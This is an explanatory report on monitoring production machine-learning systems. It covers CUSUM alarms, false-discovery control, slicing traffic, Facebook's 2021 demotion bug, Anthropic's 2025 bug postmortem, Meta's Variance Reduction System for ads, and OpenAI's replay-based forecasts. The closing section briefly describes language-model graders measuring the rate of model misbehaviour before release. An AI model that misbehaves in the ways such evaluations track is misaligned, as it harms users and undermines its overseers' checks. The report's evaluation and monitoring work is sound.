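*S*(now) = the larger of 0 and *S*(before) + *d* − *k*

Here *d* is the latest reading's deviation from normal in the direction of concern, in standard deviations, and *k* is an allowance for ordinary noise. *S* starts at zero, and the alarm goes off when it exceeds a limit, *h*. According to SigmaXL, a maker of statistical software, a pair of sums (one for rises and one for falls) with *k* = 0.5 and *h* = 4.77 gives a false alarm about once every 370 readings on average. The three-sigma rule has the same average rate.

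Suppose a nudity filter normally removes 2.00% of posts, with a standard deviation of 0.05 percentage points from hour to hour. A fault then lowers its average rate by about one standard deviation.

| Hour | Removed | Shortfall (*d*) | *S* |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 1.990% | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| 2 | 1.925% | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 1.970% | 0.6 | 1.1 |
| 4 | 1.905% | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| 5 | 1.985% | 0.3 | 2.3 |
| 6 | 1.930% | 1.4 | 3.2 |
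| 7 | 1.915% | 1.7 | 4.4 |
| 8 | 1.935% | 1.3 | 5.2 |

None of these readings would look odd by itself, yet the sum passes the limit of 4.77 in the eighth hour. For a shift of this size, CUSUM takes about 10 hours on average to raise an alarm, and the three-sigma rule takes about 44. A lower limit would detect the fault sooner but cause more false alarms.

The formula assumes that readings vary independently around a known level. Real traffic violates this assumption because it shifts predictably every evening, so operators need to remove such patterns before they apply the formula.

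### Too many series and too many observations

A three-sigma rule gives a false alarm on 0.27% of ordinary readings. That is tolerable for one series, but an operator that watches 10,000 hourly series will get about 27 false alarms an hour, or 648 a day. Engineers who investigate that many false alarms will probably start ignoring alarms.

Raising the threshold to 4.6 standard deviations cuts the total to about one false alarm a day. But if a real fault shifts a series by three standard deviations, the three-sigma rule detects it in two hours on average, while the stricter rule takes 18. Keeping the three-sigma threshold but requiring two readings in a row beyond it on the same side also gives about one false alarm a day, and detects the same fault in about six hours. This advantage shrinks if unusual hours tend to follow one another, as they often do.

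Singh tested a stricter threshold, the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted false-alarm rate by the number of features. He reports that it greatly reduced false alarms but missed more real changes. But his detailed counts show the same number of false alarms with and without the correction for batches of up to 200 records, so his experiment is weak evidence of how much the correction reduces them.

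Meta uses the consecutive rule on a platform that replays recorded user requests through new versions of its recommendation software. Some replayed requests reach services that real users depend on, so monitors watch those services and cancel the experiment after several bad checks in a row. *FIRE* (Nadgowda, Mitra and colleagues, 2026) reports that the monitors cancelled about 5% of experiments on one ranking service over three months. It acknowledges that the rule limits how long a fault lasts but can't prevent instant damage. For example, one malformed request can disable a server before the second check.

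The volume of data creates a separate problem. Suppose the share of users who hide a post rises from 1.000% to 1.005%, with 100 million observations in each period. The standard error of the difference is:

√(2 × 0.01 × 0.99 ÷ 100,000,000) = 0.0014 percentage points

The rise of 0.005 percentage points is 3.6 times the standard error, so chance would produce a difference that large less than once in 2,000 comparisons. The change is almost certainly real, but it is only 5,000 extra hidden posts in 100 million, and slightly duller posts that day could explain it. If views of videos that encourage suicide rose by the same amount, the operator should know at once. Statistical significance can't distinguish the two cases, so someone has to decide in advance how much change in each measure is acceptable.

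Potgieter and colleagues developed a test in which the user first sets the largest acceptable change in any category's share, such as two percentage points. The test then checks whether the data show a larger change, taking the sample size into account. They designed it for banks, but the reasoning also applies to a feed.

### Seasonal patterns, baselines and grouped alarms

Much of the change in a feed's data is predictable. People watch different things at midnight and at noon, so comparing each hour with the one before would set off alarms every evening. Vishnampet and colleagues found, when looking for the causes of faults, that comparing data with the same hour on the previous day produced less seasonal noise than comparing it with the previous hour. However, this still compares Saturday with Friday. Using the same hour a week earlier avoids that problem but doesn't account for public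 holidays, so some operators fit a forecasting model and apply the alarm to the difference between the forecast and the actual values.

Thresholds can also be set from a series' past data. *End-to-End Data Quality-Driven Framework for Machine Learning in Production Environment* (2025) describes a method for industrial data that records how much successive windows of data normally differ. It then compares each new difference with that record, so a series that normally varies a lot has to change more than a steady one to trigger an alarm.

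If a baseline keeps updating, faulty data may shift it until the fault looks normal. *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?* (2026) proposes updating the baseline only with batches of data that pass a set of checks. A batch fails if a feature's average or variance moves more than three standard deviations from the baseline, if too many values are missing, or if a feature freezes at one value. This keeps sudden corruption out of the baseline, but a slow decline could still pass every day's check and gradually shift the baseline, so it makes sense to keep a fixed baseline from several months ago as well.

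When one pipeline breaks, it may set off alarms on hundreds of features and every model that uses them. Grouping alarms that start together and share a source lets engineers handle them as one incident. Removing features that a model doesn't need also reduces the number of alarms. *FORTE* (2026) reports that engineers selected 48 of one recommendation model's features (43.2%) for removal after tests indicated that the model could work without them.

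Engineers still have to find the cause. Vishnampet and colleagues replace one feature at a time with a default value and measure how much the predictions change. They do this for data from before and during the fault, then rank the features by how much their influence shifted. In 11 test cases, ten of them simulated, the top 30 features included 15 of the 22 corrupted ones, with at least one in every case. A method based on correlations, which needs less computation, found 7 of 20. The team's method works less well for detecting faults than for diagnosing them. When the team ran it continuously as an alarm, too many alerts were false because it could not separate corrupted features from other kinds of change.

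### Drifter, an early published system

Outbrain, which recommends articles and adverts on other companies' websites, published one of the earlier detailed accounts of such a system, *Drifter* (Škrlj, Ki-Tov and colleagues, 2023). The paper describes a small program that reads a model's training data. For each feature, the program calculates coverage (the share of records with a value), cardinality (the number of different values) and a score for how much the feature reveals about the outcome, such as a click.

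The alarm rules are simple. One compares a feature's current figure with an earlier one and alerts the team if the difference exceeds a set threshold. Another flags features whose standard deviation is more than half their average. Škrlj and colleagues found that engineers could usually understand the problem from plain differences over a chosen period.

Each copy of Drifter needs only two processor threads and less than a gigabyte of memory to handle millions of training records a minute. It limits computation by estimating the number of different values instead of counting them, and by restricting how many combinations of features it examines. Outbrain used it on a system that makes up to a billion predictions per second.

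In the main example, a feature that several teams had worked on disappeared from the data for a while, and its coverage and score fell. When the feature came back, its score recovered but varied more than before, which indicated that the process producing it had changed. An alarm for missing values alone would have stopped when the feature returned, and engineers would have thought everything was back to normal.

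Outbrain's engineers also learned that Drifter had to read data that had gone through the same processing steps as the model's inputs, because the raw logs could look normal when those inputs were faulty. The paper gives no figures for false alarms, missed faults or time saved, so the evidence that Drifter works consists of examples.

### Monitoring in 2025 and 2026

Newer systems cover more models and detect faults faster. In October 2025, Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* described checks that run by default on every model on a platform that makes more than 15 million predictions per second at its peak. They cover missing values, drift and differences between training and live data, and engineers can split the results by region. Uber reports that it now detects anomalies within minutes, and that declines in quality that used to linger for days surface within hours.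 Meta (2024) reported that, for its advertising models, automatic checks on each new copy of a model had cut corrupted copies by 74% over two years, and better diagnostic tools had halved the time needed to find the causes of faults.

Some operators have also started to count silent failures directly. *Single-Token Expected-Value Scoring for Cold-Start Candidate Ranking* (2026) describes a ranking service that falls back on a simple rule when its language model returns no usable score. Users get a ranked list either way, so the service records the outcome of every scoring call. About 99.95% of calls finish without an error but only 99.8% give a usable score, so about 0.15% fail silently. One alarm covers a short window to catch sudden breakdowns, and another covers a long window to catch slow decline.

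Clicks on a title depend heavily on where the system places it, so an alarm triggered by a fall in clicks may reflect the placement rather than the title. Netflix corrects for this by choosing some recommendations partly at random and recording the probability of each choice (Guo, Tong and colleagues, 2026, *Beyond Raw Engagement*). Responses to unlikely choices then count for more, as rarely sampled items do in Pinterest's prevalence estimates. Netflix uses the results to estimate how much engagement it would lose if it replaced a title with the next-best one.

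Engineers tracking this measure saw it drop suddenly for one title while it stayed fairly steady for similar titles. They found that the training data had misattributed positive responses to the title. An alarm on input features could easily have missed this error because it was in the record of what users did. When Netflix removed rows of titles from its homepage in 11 experiments, a version of the measure accounted for 82% of the variation in the actual losses. Guo and colleagues do not report how many other sudden drops were false alarms.

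*MOSS* (2026) describes a system that checks product recommendations every four hours, using AI to score their relevance. In one incident, the system traced a fault to a particular category and component, and engineers fixed it before the next run.

These are mostly companies' accounts of their own tools. *Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 academic papers and industry publications, of which 78 presented a monitoring method or tool. Only nine of the 78 evaluated it in live use, and 45 included no formal evaluation. Faster detection of data faults probably protects users, but Uber and Meta measured the faults and not the harm to users.

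### The Facebook ranking failure

In October 2021, Facebook's engineers noticed a surge of misinformation in the News Feed, the app's main feed. The Verge's *A Facebook bug led to increased views of harmful content over six months* (2022), based on an internal report, attributes the surge to a failure of demotion, or downranking, which limits how widely a post is shown without deleting it. Facebook demotes several kinds of posts, including those from accounts that fact-checkers have repeatedly found to spread misinformation. When demotion failed, views of these accounts' posts rose by as much as 30% worldwide.

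The engineers couldn't find the cause. The surge faded after a few weeks, then flared up repeatedly until they fixed the fault on 11 March 2022. The investigation found that Facebook had also failed to demote probable nudity, violence and Russian state media during this period. According to the internal documents, the fault dated from 2019 but had no noticeable effect until October 2021. Facebook classed the incident as level one, the second-highest level of severity.

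Meta's spokesman, Joe Osborne, confirmed the incident but disputed its importance. He said the company had "detected inconsistencies in downranking on five separate occasions", which coincided with small, temporary rises in internal measures. Meta had traced the inconsistencies to a software bug and fixed it, he said, and the bug had no meaningful long-term effect on the company's metrics and didn't affect posts that qualified for deletion.

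The internal report said that the fault had exposed up to half of all News Feed views to potential "integrity risks". Osborne later replied that only a "very small" number of posts were eligible for demotion. *Another Facebook mishap proves it's too big to manage* (Carpenter, 2022) pointed out that he offered no data. Both statements could be true, because half of all views may have passed through a faulty system even if few of them were of posts it should have demoted. Neither Meta nor the leaked report, as The Verge described it, gave the number of extra harmful views, so outsiders can't judge how much damage the bug did.

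Facebook's monitoring detected the surge within weeks at most, but the engineers took about five months to find the fault. A rise in views of misinformation has many possible causes, such as a big news story or a new tactic by the people who post it. Tracking how often the classifiers flagged posts might not have helped either, since they could have kept flagging posts while the ranking software ignored the flags.

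### Testing whether safeguards still act

An operator can settle that question by sending test items with known correct outcomes through the live system, instead of inferring from ordinary traffic whether the safeguard worked. To test demotion, for example, engineers could put two copies of the same post into a request from a test account and mark one as coming from a repeat spreader of misinformation. The marked copy should rank far below the other. If the two appear side by side, the demotion has failed, regardless of that day's news.

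Tests of this kind also help show whether a change in a filter's activity comes from a fault or from a change in what people upload. Suppose a nudity filter's removals fall and CUSUM raises an alarm. If the filter still removes all 300 test images, people are probably uploading less nudity, or the uploads have changed in a way that the test images don't cover. If it removes only 200, the filter or something connected to it is broken. An assistant's operator can do the same with fixed messages from a fictional user in crisis, checking that each one still brings up a helpline.

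Detecting faults that come and go takes repeated tests. By the rule of three, about 300 independent tests give a 95% chance of catching a fault that affects 1% of requests. Running 300 tests an hour adds almost no load to a service that handles billions of requests.

The calculation only works if the tests can trigger the fault. If demotion fails only in one version of the app and no test request comes from that version, a million tests will all pass. Nadgowda and colleagues describe a bug at Meta that passed its pre-release checks because it depended on a rare combination of timing and delays. Engineers discovered it only when replayed requests triggered it repeatedly and servers began to crash. Varying the country, device and time of day of test requests makes finding such bugs more likely. Osborne gave no details of the Facebook bug, so we cannot know whether test items would have caught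 it in 2019.

Test items must pass through the same servers and settings as real requests, because a safeguard can work on a separate test system and fail on the live one. The operator must also keep them out of users' feeds and the training data. Test items go out of date, so a filter may recognise every test image from last year but miss most of this year's harmful posts. Passing the tests therefore shows only that the filter is connected and acting, and the operator still has to measure its recall on freshly labelled samples.

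## Finding failures confined to one part of the population

If no test requests come from a particular version of the app, testing cannot reveal faults confined to that version. Real people use it, so an operator can look for such faults by dividing user traffic into slices and comparing them.

Say that 2% of outcomes on a service are normally bad, and that the rate jumps to 30% in a slice with 0.8% of the traffic. The overall rate becomes:

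0.008 × 30% + 0.992 × 2% = 2.22%

On a service that makes 100 billion decisions a day, that is 224 million extra bad outcomes daily. This raises the overall rate by a ninth, which may well set off an alarm. But the overall rate would rise just as much if everybody's recommendations had become slightly worse, and engineers would look for the cause of that in different places. Splitting the figures shows them that one slice's rate is fifteen times what it was and that nothing else has changed.

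### When the average improves and every group does worse

An overall rate can also move in the wrong direction. In this invented example, a video service has a larger share of adult viewers in June than in May because teenagers are busy with exams.

| | Share of views, May | Harmful, May | Share of views, June | Harmful, June |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Teenagers | 30% | 5.0% | 10% | 6.0% |
| Adults | 70% | 1.0% | 90% | 1.2% |
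| Everyone | 100% | 2.20% | 100% | 1.68% |

The rate of harm has risen by a fifth among both teenagers and adults, yet the overall rate has fallen by almost a quarter. This is because adults see less harmful material than teenagers and now make up more of the audience. Statisticians call this Simpson's paradox, and Kim and colleagues give it as one reason they distrust broad averages of recommendation quality.

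The usual remedy is to hold the mix constant. With June's rates and May's shares, the overall figure is 0.30 × 6.0% + 0.70 × 1.2% = 2.64%, a fifth higher than in May. This works only if the operator has split the traffic by the feature that changed. An operator that had split these views by phone model instead might still have concluded that June was safer.

### Choosing the slices

Most operators start with a list of user groups that engineers write by hand, based on country, language, age band, device, app version, and whether the user is new or long-standing. A good list also includes groups for whom a mistake would be especially serious, such as children. Everyone understands what these groups mean, and the operator can track the same ones for years.

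Handwritten lists tend to miss faults that need two or three conditions at once. A filter might work in Arabic and work on old phones, but fail on old phones set to Arabic. Checking every combination quickly becomes impractical. With ten features of ten values each, there are 100 slices defined by one feature, 4,500 defined by two and 120,000 defined by three. Counting every combination of one to ten features gives about 26 billion slices.

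Narrower slices also contain less data. A slice defined by three of these features has a thousandth of the traffic on average, so a labelled sample of 10,000 views contains about ten from it. Operators can search much smaller slices using signals that need no labels, such as how often people hide or report an item, but these signals are weaker evidence of harm.

*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (2018) introduced Slice Finder, a program that searches for large, easily described subsets of the data, or slices, where a model does badly. It begins with slices defined by one feature, such as all users in Brazil. For each slice it calculates an *effect size*, the gap between the slice and everyone else divided by how much individual outcomes vary. If the effect size is large enough and a statistical test suggests the gap isn't due to chance, the program lists the slice for the engineers.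 It then divides the remaining slices by a second feature, and later a third, until it has found as many problem slices as the engineers asked for. It doesn't divide slices already on the list, so engineers see "users in Brazil" once instead of many overlapping versions.

For the slice that jumped to 30%, the gap is 28 percentage points and the effect size is about 0.83, which is large by the usual convention. Effect size can understate rare harms. If a harm affects 0.07% of people in general and 0.7% of people in one slice, the effect size is only 0.10, and even values around 0.2 are considered small. An operator looking for rare and serious harm would do better to rank slices by the ratio of the two rates or by the number of extra people harmed.

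Slice Finder needs features that are already columns in a log, and a chat assistant's log has no column for "questions about a relative's medication". Other programs group similar examples and look for groups where the model does badly, but *What Is Wrong with My Model?* (2024) warns that the results can mislead. A program may find twenty bad answers about medication and present medication as the weak spot, although the model handles most medication questions well. With the paper's own tool, SemSlicer, an engineer describes a slice in words and the tool tries to find every example that fits. This is a good way to check a suspected weakness, but the engineer has to suspect it first. Some operators now have AI agents propose groups of users to inspect.

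### Separating real faults from chance

If the operator tested each of the 124,600 slices above at the common 5% significance threshold, about 6,200 would look faulty even if nothing were wrong.

The Bonferroni correction from the previous section would remove nearly all of them, along with many real faults. The Benjamini–Hochberg procedure is less strict. It limits the *false discovery rate*, which is the expected share of false alarms among the slices flagged. *Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* (2026) uses it to flag groups for whom a model performs unusually well or badly. The operator first calculates a p-value for each slice, meaning the probability of a gap at least that large if the slice were really no different. It sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a limit that rises with its rank:

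limit = (rank ÷ number of slices) × permitted false discovery rate

It then finds the largest p-value that is within its limit, and flags that slice and every slice with a smaller p-value. Here are the six smallest p-values from a search of ten slices, with a permitted rate of 5%. The other four are all above 0.1.

| Rank | p-value | Limit |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1 | 0.0004 | 0.005 |
| 2 | 0.003 | 0.010 |
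| 3 | 0.016 | 0.015 |
| 4 | 0.019 | 0.020 |
| 5 | 0.032 | 0.025 |
| 6 | 0.041 | 0.030 |

The operator flags four slices, including the one ranked third, even though it misses its own limit. The operator would have flagged six slices with no correction and two with the Bonferroni correction.

*SPADE* (2026) explains that the procedure's guarantee holds when the tests are independent or positively dependent, which roughly means that they tend to err in the same direction. Tests of "Spanish speakers" and "Spanish speakers on iPhones" probably do, but other slices of a real population can break this condition. If an operator tests whether men do worse than everyone else and whether women do, a chance error that makes men's results look worse makes women's look better by comparison. The Benjamini–Yekutieli correction covers every kind of dependence by dividing the permitted rate by the sum 1 +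 ½ + ⅓ + …, with one term for each slice. For ten slices this lowers 5% to 1.7%, and the operator would flag only two. For 124,600 slices the rate falls to 0.4%.

*Empirical Likelihood-Based Fairness Auditing* proves its guarantee on the assumption that no group's share of the population is close to zero, so the guarantee may not hold when looking for faults confined to a thousandth of the traffic.

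Testing the worst slice on the same data used to find it is also a mistake. The worst of thousands of slices looks bad partly through luck, so a fair test needs data that wasn't used to choose it. The simplest solution is to search Monday's traffic and test the findings on Tuesday's. *Adaptive discovery of effect modification in matched observational studies* (2026) describes a method that avoids setting aside whole days. The analyst chooses groups while seeing only part of the information in each test result, and the method uses the hidden part to control errors.

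All these methods limit false alarms, but they do not ensure that the operator finds a real fault, and a bigger search makes finding one harder. A lone faulty slice among 124,600 is flagged only if its p-value is below about 0.0000004, compared with 0.001 on a list of fifty. It therefore makes sense to test children, the main languages and other groups of particular concern as a short list, separately from the big search.

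### Anthropic's three bugs in August and September 2025

In early August 2025, users of Claude, Anthropic's assistant, began to report that its answers had become worse. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* attributes the decline to three bugs that overlapped in time. Anthropic runs Claude on three kinds of chip, made by Amazon, Nvidia and Google, and also offers it through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, so a fault could affect some customers but not others.

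The earliest bug, on 5 August, sent some requests for the Sonnet 4 model to servers that Anthropic had set up for a forthcoming version able to handle a million tokens (words or parts of words) at a time. At first it misdirected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they spread the load between servers, which unintentionally sent many more short requests to the servers meant for long ones. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests were misdirected. The share peaked at 0.18% on Amazon's cloud service and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's.

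On 25 August a faulty setting on the Google chips caused a second problem. Models occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that made no sense in context, so someone who asked a question in English might find a Thai greeting in the middle of the answer, and programmers got obvious syntax errors in their code. The setting affected Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 for three days and Sonnet 4 for about a week, until Anthropic reversed the change on 2 September.

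The third bug was the hardest to find. A language model calculates a probability for every possible next token, and Anthropic used a fast approximate method to pick out the most probable ones. Under certain conditions this method returned completely wrong results. A workaround from December 2024 had accidentally hidden the problem until 26 August, when engineers removed it because they believed they had fixed the original cause. The same prompt could then work once and fail the next time, and the fault could appear or disappear depending on whether debugging tools were on. Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Haiku 3.5 and thinks it may also have affected Opus 3 and some Sonnet 4 requests. It reversed the change for Haiku on 4 September and for Opus 3 on 12 September. It never reproduced the bug on Sonnet 4, but reversed the change there too as a precaution.

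#### Why it took so long

At first Anthropic could not distinguish the complaints from the usual complaints about any popular product, and it opened an investigation only in late August. By then the reports contradicted each other, because some people were getting bad answers while others saw nothing wrong, and the symptoms differed by model and platform. When complaints jumped on 29 August, nobody immediately connected the increase with that day's change to the servers.

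Anthropic tests new versions of Claude on benchmarks and releases them to small groups first, but its tests did not detect the problems users were reporting. One reason was that Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake, so a damaged model could still reach the right final answer. Anthropic also admits that it relied too heavily on noisy evaluations, whose scores vary enough from run to run to hide a modest decline. Engineers needed to see the bad conversations to reproduce the bugs, but the company's privacy rules restrict when they may read conversations, especially those that users have not submitted as feedback.

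Slicing the data by type of server might have exposed the routing bug much sooner, though operators usually think of slices as groups of people. If the logs recorded the type of server and the length of each request, operators could have counted the short requests on long-text servers. That count should have been close to zero, and any rise would have been suspicious whatever the quality of the answers.

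#### Requests and users

During the investigation, Anthropic posted notices, later collected as *Model output quality* (2025). On 9 September, it told customers that the routing bug had affected "a small percentage" of Sonnet 4 requests. In the postmortem eight days later, it added that about 30% of the people using Claude Code, its programming tool, had had at least one message sent to the wrong type of server.

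These statements are compatible. If each message has a 0.8% chance of being misrouted, someone who sends 45 messages has a 30% chance of being affected at least once, and programmers can easily send that many in a few days. But Anthropic's routing was also "sticky", so follow-ups to a misrouted request would probably go to the same wrong server, which concentrates the errors on fewer people. If 1,000 users each send 50 messages and 400 of the 50,000 are misrouted, about 330 people are affected when each message is routed independently, most of them only once. The same 400 errors would fall on just eight people if every user stayed on one server throughout, and all of those eight people's messages would be misrouted.

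The rate per request is 0.8% in both cases, but in the second case the service is broken for the few people affected. Anthropic published the share of requests and the share of Claude Code users affected by its worst bug. It said that some users had suffered more severely than others, but not how many.

Anthropic promised evaluations that can better tell a working system from a broken one, continuous quality checks on the live service, and tools for investigating users' complaints while preserving their privacy. It had already added a test for out-of-place characters. InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) quotes a programmer, Mike Hearn, criticising the "apparent absence of unit tests", the small automatic checks that programmers write for individual pieces of code. That seems a fair criticism of the third bug, where a single function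 returned wrong results. A unit test of that function would not have caught the misrouted requests, because the servers were working as designed but receiving the wrong traffic.

### Adverts that some groups never see

People whom an advertising system passes over don't see the advert they missed, so they can't complain about it as Claude's users could about a bad answer. The advertiser may not notice that these people were missed either. *Auditing for Racial Discrimination in the Delivery of Education Ads* (2024) cites several earlier audits in which Meta delivered housing and job adverts unequally by race and gender, even when the advertiser had chosen a balanced audience.

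The auction that decides which advert a person sees can produce this result without anyone intending it. Imana, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *External Evaluation of Discrimination Mitigation Efforts in Meta's Ad Delivery*, give the formula:

total value = advertiser's bid × estimated action rate + quality score

The estimated action rate is the predicted chance that the person will do what the advertiser wants, such as click. In an invented example, an employer bids 10 for a job advert with a quality score of 0.10. The model predicts that a man has a 3% chance of clicking and a woman a 2% chance. The advert's total value is 0.40 for him and 0.30 for her. If the best rival advert has a total value of 0.35 for both, he sees the job advert and she doesn't, even though their predicted chances of clicking differ by only one percentage point.

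ProPublica first reported in 2016 that Facebook let housing advertisers exclude Black users. Facebook closed several such loopholes over the next few years, but researchers kept finding unequal ad delivery. In June 2022 the US Justice Department sued Meta, alleging that it intentionally classified users by protected characteristics and that its algorithms affected groups differently. They settled within a week. According to the Justice Department's summary, Meta paid the maximum penalty of $115,054, gave up a tool for finding audiences similar to an advertiser's existing customers, and agreed to build what became the Variance Reduction System (VRS).

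#### How the Variance Reduction System works

For each housing advert, VRS compares each group's share of the advert's views with its share of all the adverts Meta showed to the eligible audience over the previous 30 days. The "variance" (not the statistical quantity) is half the sum of the absolute differences between these shares. If men and women each account for half of the 30-day views, but men get 40% of the advert's views and women 60%, the variance is ½ × (10% + 10%) = 10%. This means a tenth of the advert's views would have to move from women to men to match the 30-day shares.

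When delivery becomes unequal, VRS changes the advertiser's bids. In the job advert example, raising the bid for people like the woman from 10 to 13 would lift the total value to 0.36, just enough to win. The model that chooses these changes receives a numerical summary of the viewer and the latest measurement of variance, but never anyone's race or gender. It learns which changes tend to reduce the variance. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if the system achieves its goal, the result is the same as if it had used race and gender directly.

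The settlement set targets for the share of adverts that must stay within 10% variance and the share that must stay within 5%. The consultancy Guidehouse checked Meta's results every four months. The table shows the targets for housing adverts with at least 300 views, alongside the results from the June and October 2024 editions of Guidehouse's *VRS Compliance Metrics Verification*.

| Variance | Target | January–April 2024 | May–August 2024 |
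|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Sex, up to 10% | 90.2% | 94.2% | 93.7% |
| Sex, up to 5% | 78.3% | 84.2% | 86.3% |
| Estimated race, up to 10% | 80.1% | 81.4% | 83.8% |
| Estimated race, up to 5% | 56.8% | 59.5% | 64.0% |

Meta met every target in all five reviews from January 2023 to August 2024. Guidehouse's calculations matched Meta's to a tenth of a percentage point, but Guidehouse worked from totals that Meta supplied, so the match is weaker evidence than it seems. Meta also proposed and paid Guidehouse, with the Justice Department's consent. The reviews still found faults. Guidehouse ran artificial data through Meta's process, and the odd results led Meta to discover that its software had been drawing some audience samples that were too small. Meta fixed this in January 2024. Guidehouse's June 2024 report also found that Meta had left some adverts out of the figures because their advertisers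 had ticked more than one category. Neither fault was large enough to change the finding that Meta had met its targets.

#### An outside test

Imana and colleagues tested VRS without access to Meta's internal data. They ran the same advert twice, declaring it as a housing advert only once so that VRS would switch on for that run. They didn't use a real housing advert because it would have needed the label both times. Meta doesn't tell advertisers the race of the people reached, so they built audiences from North Carolina's public voter records, using only Black voters from some regions and only white voters from others. They could then work out the racial split from Meta's regional figures.

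The variance by race was above 10% in all 18 comparisons without VRS. With VRS, it was below 10% in all 18 and below 5% in 15. The researchers had to estimate the eligible shares from the adverts VRS had delivered, which somewhat favours VRS. But the audience sizes Meta reported gave nearly the same shares, so the basic finding looks sound.

Although VRS brought this improvement, the adverts that used it reached 9.8% fewer people on average across all 36 pairs and cost 12% more per person reached. In four of six tests with an advert for a hair product, both of the groups being compared saw less of it with VRS. Running four separate campaigns with equal budgets, for Black men, Black women, white men and white women, generally reached more people in every group than VRS did for the same money.

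Imana and colleagues also criticise the settlement's targets for counting views rather than users. An advert that 100 men see once each and one woman sees 100 times therefore has a variance of zero. The targets also count every advert equally, regardless of how many views it gets. In a sample of political adverts, the largest 19% accounted for 79% of all views. If housing adverts follow the same pattern, Meta could have met the 81% target for race on adverts with more than 1,000 views while leaving most views uncorrected. There is no evidence that Meta did this, but it would not be visible in the published figures.

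Meta voluntarily extended VRS to job and credit adverts but published no targets for them. When the researchers declared the hair advert as one of these, 55–60% of its views went to Black users, compared with 43–44% when they declared it as housing and 60–65% without VRS. The evidence is limited to one advert and three audiences, but it suggests that the voluntary version was much weaker. Ebadolahi (2025), in *Addressing Discrimination in Social Media Ad Delivery*, argues that protection should cover all economic opportunities, including insurance, education and health care.

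#### After the settlement

The Justice Department announced in January 2023 that court oversight would last until 27 June 2026. That date has passed, and neither side appears to have said publicly whether VRS is still running. Guidehouse's October 2024 report, revised that December, seems to be the last one published. If so, almost 22 months of the term have no public results.

Meta's *Special Ad Categories*, dated May 2026, still bars housing advertisers from choosing an audience by gender or postcode. ConductAtlas (2026), a service that tracks changes to companies' policies, compared copies of a related Meta page from 28 June and 1 August and found no sentences added or removed. But these rules limit only advertisers' choices, and VRS corrects what Meta's own auction does after those choices are made. Meta never told advertisers how VRS changed their bids, so they couldn't directly tell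 if it stopped. Repeating the paired tests would be one way to find out.

### Measuring harm by group without collecting group data

According to Guidehouse, Meta's user database contains no record of race, either stated or inferred. Many people would be alarmed if it did, because the record could leak or be used for the discrimination it was meant to detect. But checking whether adverts reach Black and white users equally requires some information about users' race.

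Meta estimated race from surnames and postcodes using Bayesian Improved Surname Geocoding. Suppose, for simplicity, that there are only two groups, and that 60% of Americans with a certain surname are Black and 40% are white. Suppose also that white Americans are four times as likely as Black Americans to live in a certain area. The odds that someone with that surname in that area is Black are then 0.6 × 1 to 0.4 × 4, a probability of about 27%. Meta uses a 50% threshold to assign people to groups, so it would count everyone with that surname in that area as white, although more than a quarter of them are Black.

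Assigning people to the wrong group tends to make inequality look smaller. If a service harms 15% of one group and 5% of another equally large group, and the method puts a fifth of each group in the other, the measured rates are 13% and 7%, so the gap shrinks from ten percentage points to six. An operator can correct for this if it knows the error rate, but that rate may differ between regions and slices. The method also depends on American census data, and surnames don't help identify people who are disabled or gay.

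Meta also adds random noise to the counts, a technique called differential privacy. Without noise, someone who saw a group's total before and after one person viewed an advert could work out that person's estimated race. The noise makes it hard to tell whether any one person is in the data, but it distorts small counts most. An error of ten views matters far more in a count of 30 than in a count of 3,000, so the measurements are least accurate for adverts with few views and for small minorities. Imana and colleagues complain that Meta doesn't disclose in its documentation how much noise it adds, although Guidehouse notes that the agreement with the Justice Department defines the settings. They also question what the noise protects, since anyone who knows a person's surname and postcode can make the same estimate with the published method.

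Instead of guessing users' race or health status, an operator could ask volunteers for it, and have an outside body hold the answers and release only group totals. But volunteers may differ from other users. Small groups are also a problem, because if 20,000 people reply, a group that makes up 1% of them has 200 members, too few to split by language and phone.

Engineers can also search for badly served users without knowing which groups they belong to. Using Slice Finder, they could find that people in certain postcodes with older phones rarely see job adverts, and fix that without asking anyone's race. The search would miss a group whose members are spread evenly across postcodes and phones, because no recorded feature would separate them from everyone else.

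## Testing changes on live users

Many of the faults described so far began with a change the operator made deliberately. For example, complaints about Claude jumped on the day Anthropic made a routine change to how it spread requests between servers. Large platforms make such changes constantly. *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026) reports that a platform with more than 10 million monthly users runs from 10,000 to over 100,000 experiments a year. The paper draws on a workshop with 26 experts from 15 platforms and four universities.

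A change can go through four kinds of test. For example, engineers may want a video feed to show more from accounts that people don't follow. They begin with *offline tests*, which score the new model on stored data, such as records of which videos people finished last month. These tests catch a broken model with little effort, but they cover only the cases already collected. The engineers can then *replay* recent requests through the new version to see what it would have shown. The cases are realistic, but no user sees the results, so replay can't show how people would react.

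An *A/B test* gives the change to randomly chosen users and compares them with users of the old version, usually for three days to three months. Since only chance decides who gets the change, a large difference between the groups is good evidence that the change caused it. After release, the operator may keep a random group of users on the old version for months. This *holdout* can reveal effects that develop too slowly for an A/B test to detect.

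### Replaying past conversations

OpenAI has tried replay on ChatGPT, as Williams, Sheahan and colleagues describe in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took random messages from recent conversations, using only those of people who allow it, and removed identifying details. They kept each conversation only up to the chosen message and had the new model write the next answer. Language models then graded the answers for known kinds of misbehaviour and searched for new kinds. The share of bad answers is a forecast of the share after release, which OpenAI can check by running the same graders on real traffic.

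OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) covered about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the team fixed its forecasts for 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the real rates. Across all the releases, the typical forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Where the real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, replay predicted the direction correctly in 12 of 13 cases, compared with seven for OpenAI's usual set of deliberately difficult prompts. However, compared with simply assuming that nothing would change, replay was closer for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4 and no better overall.

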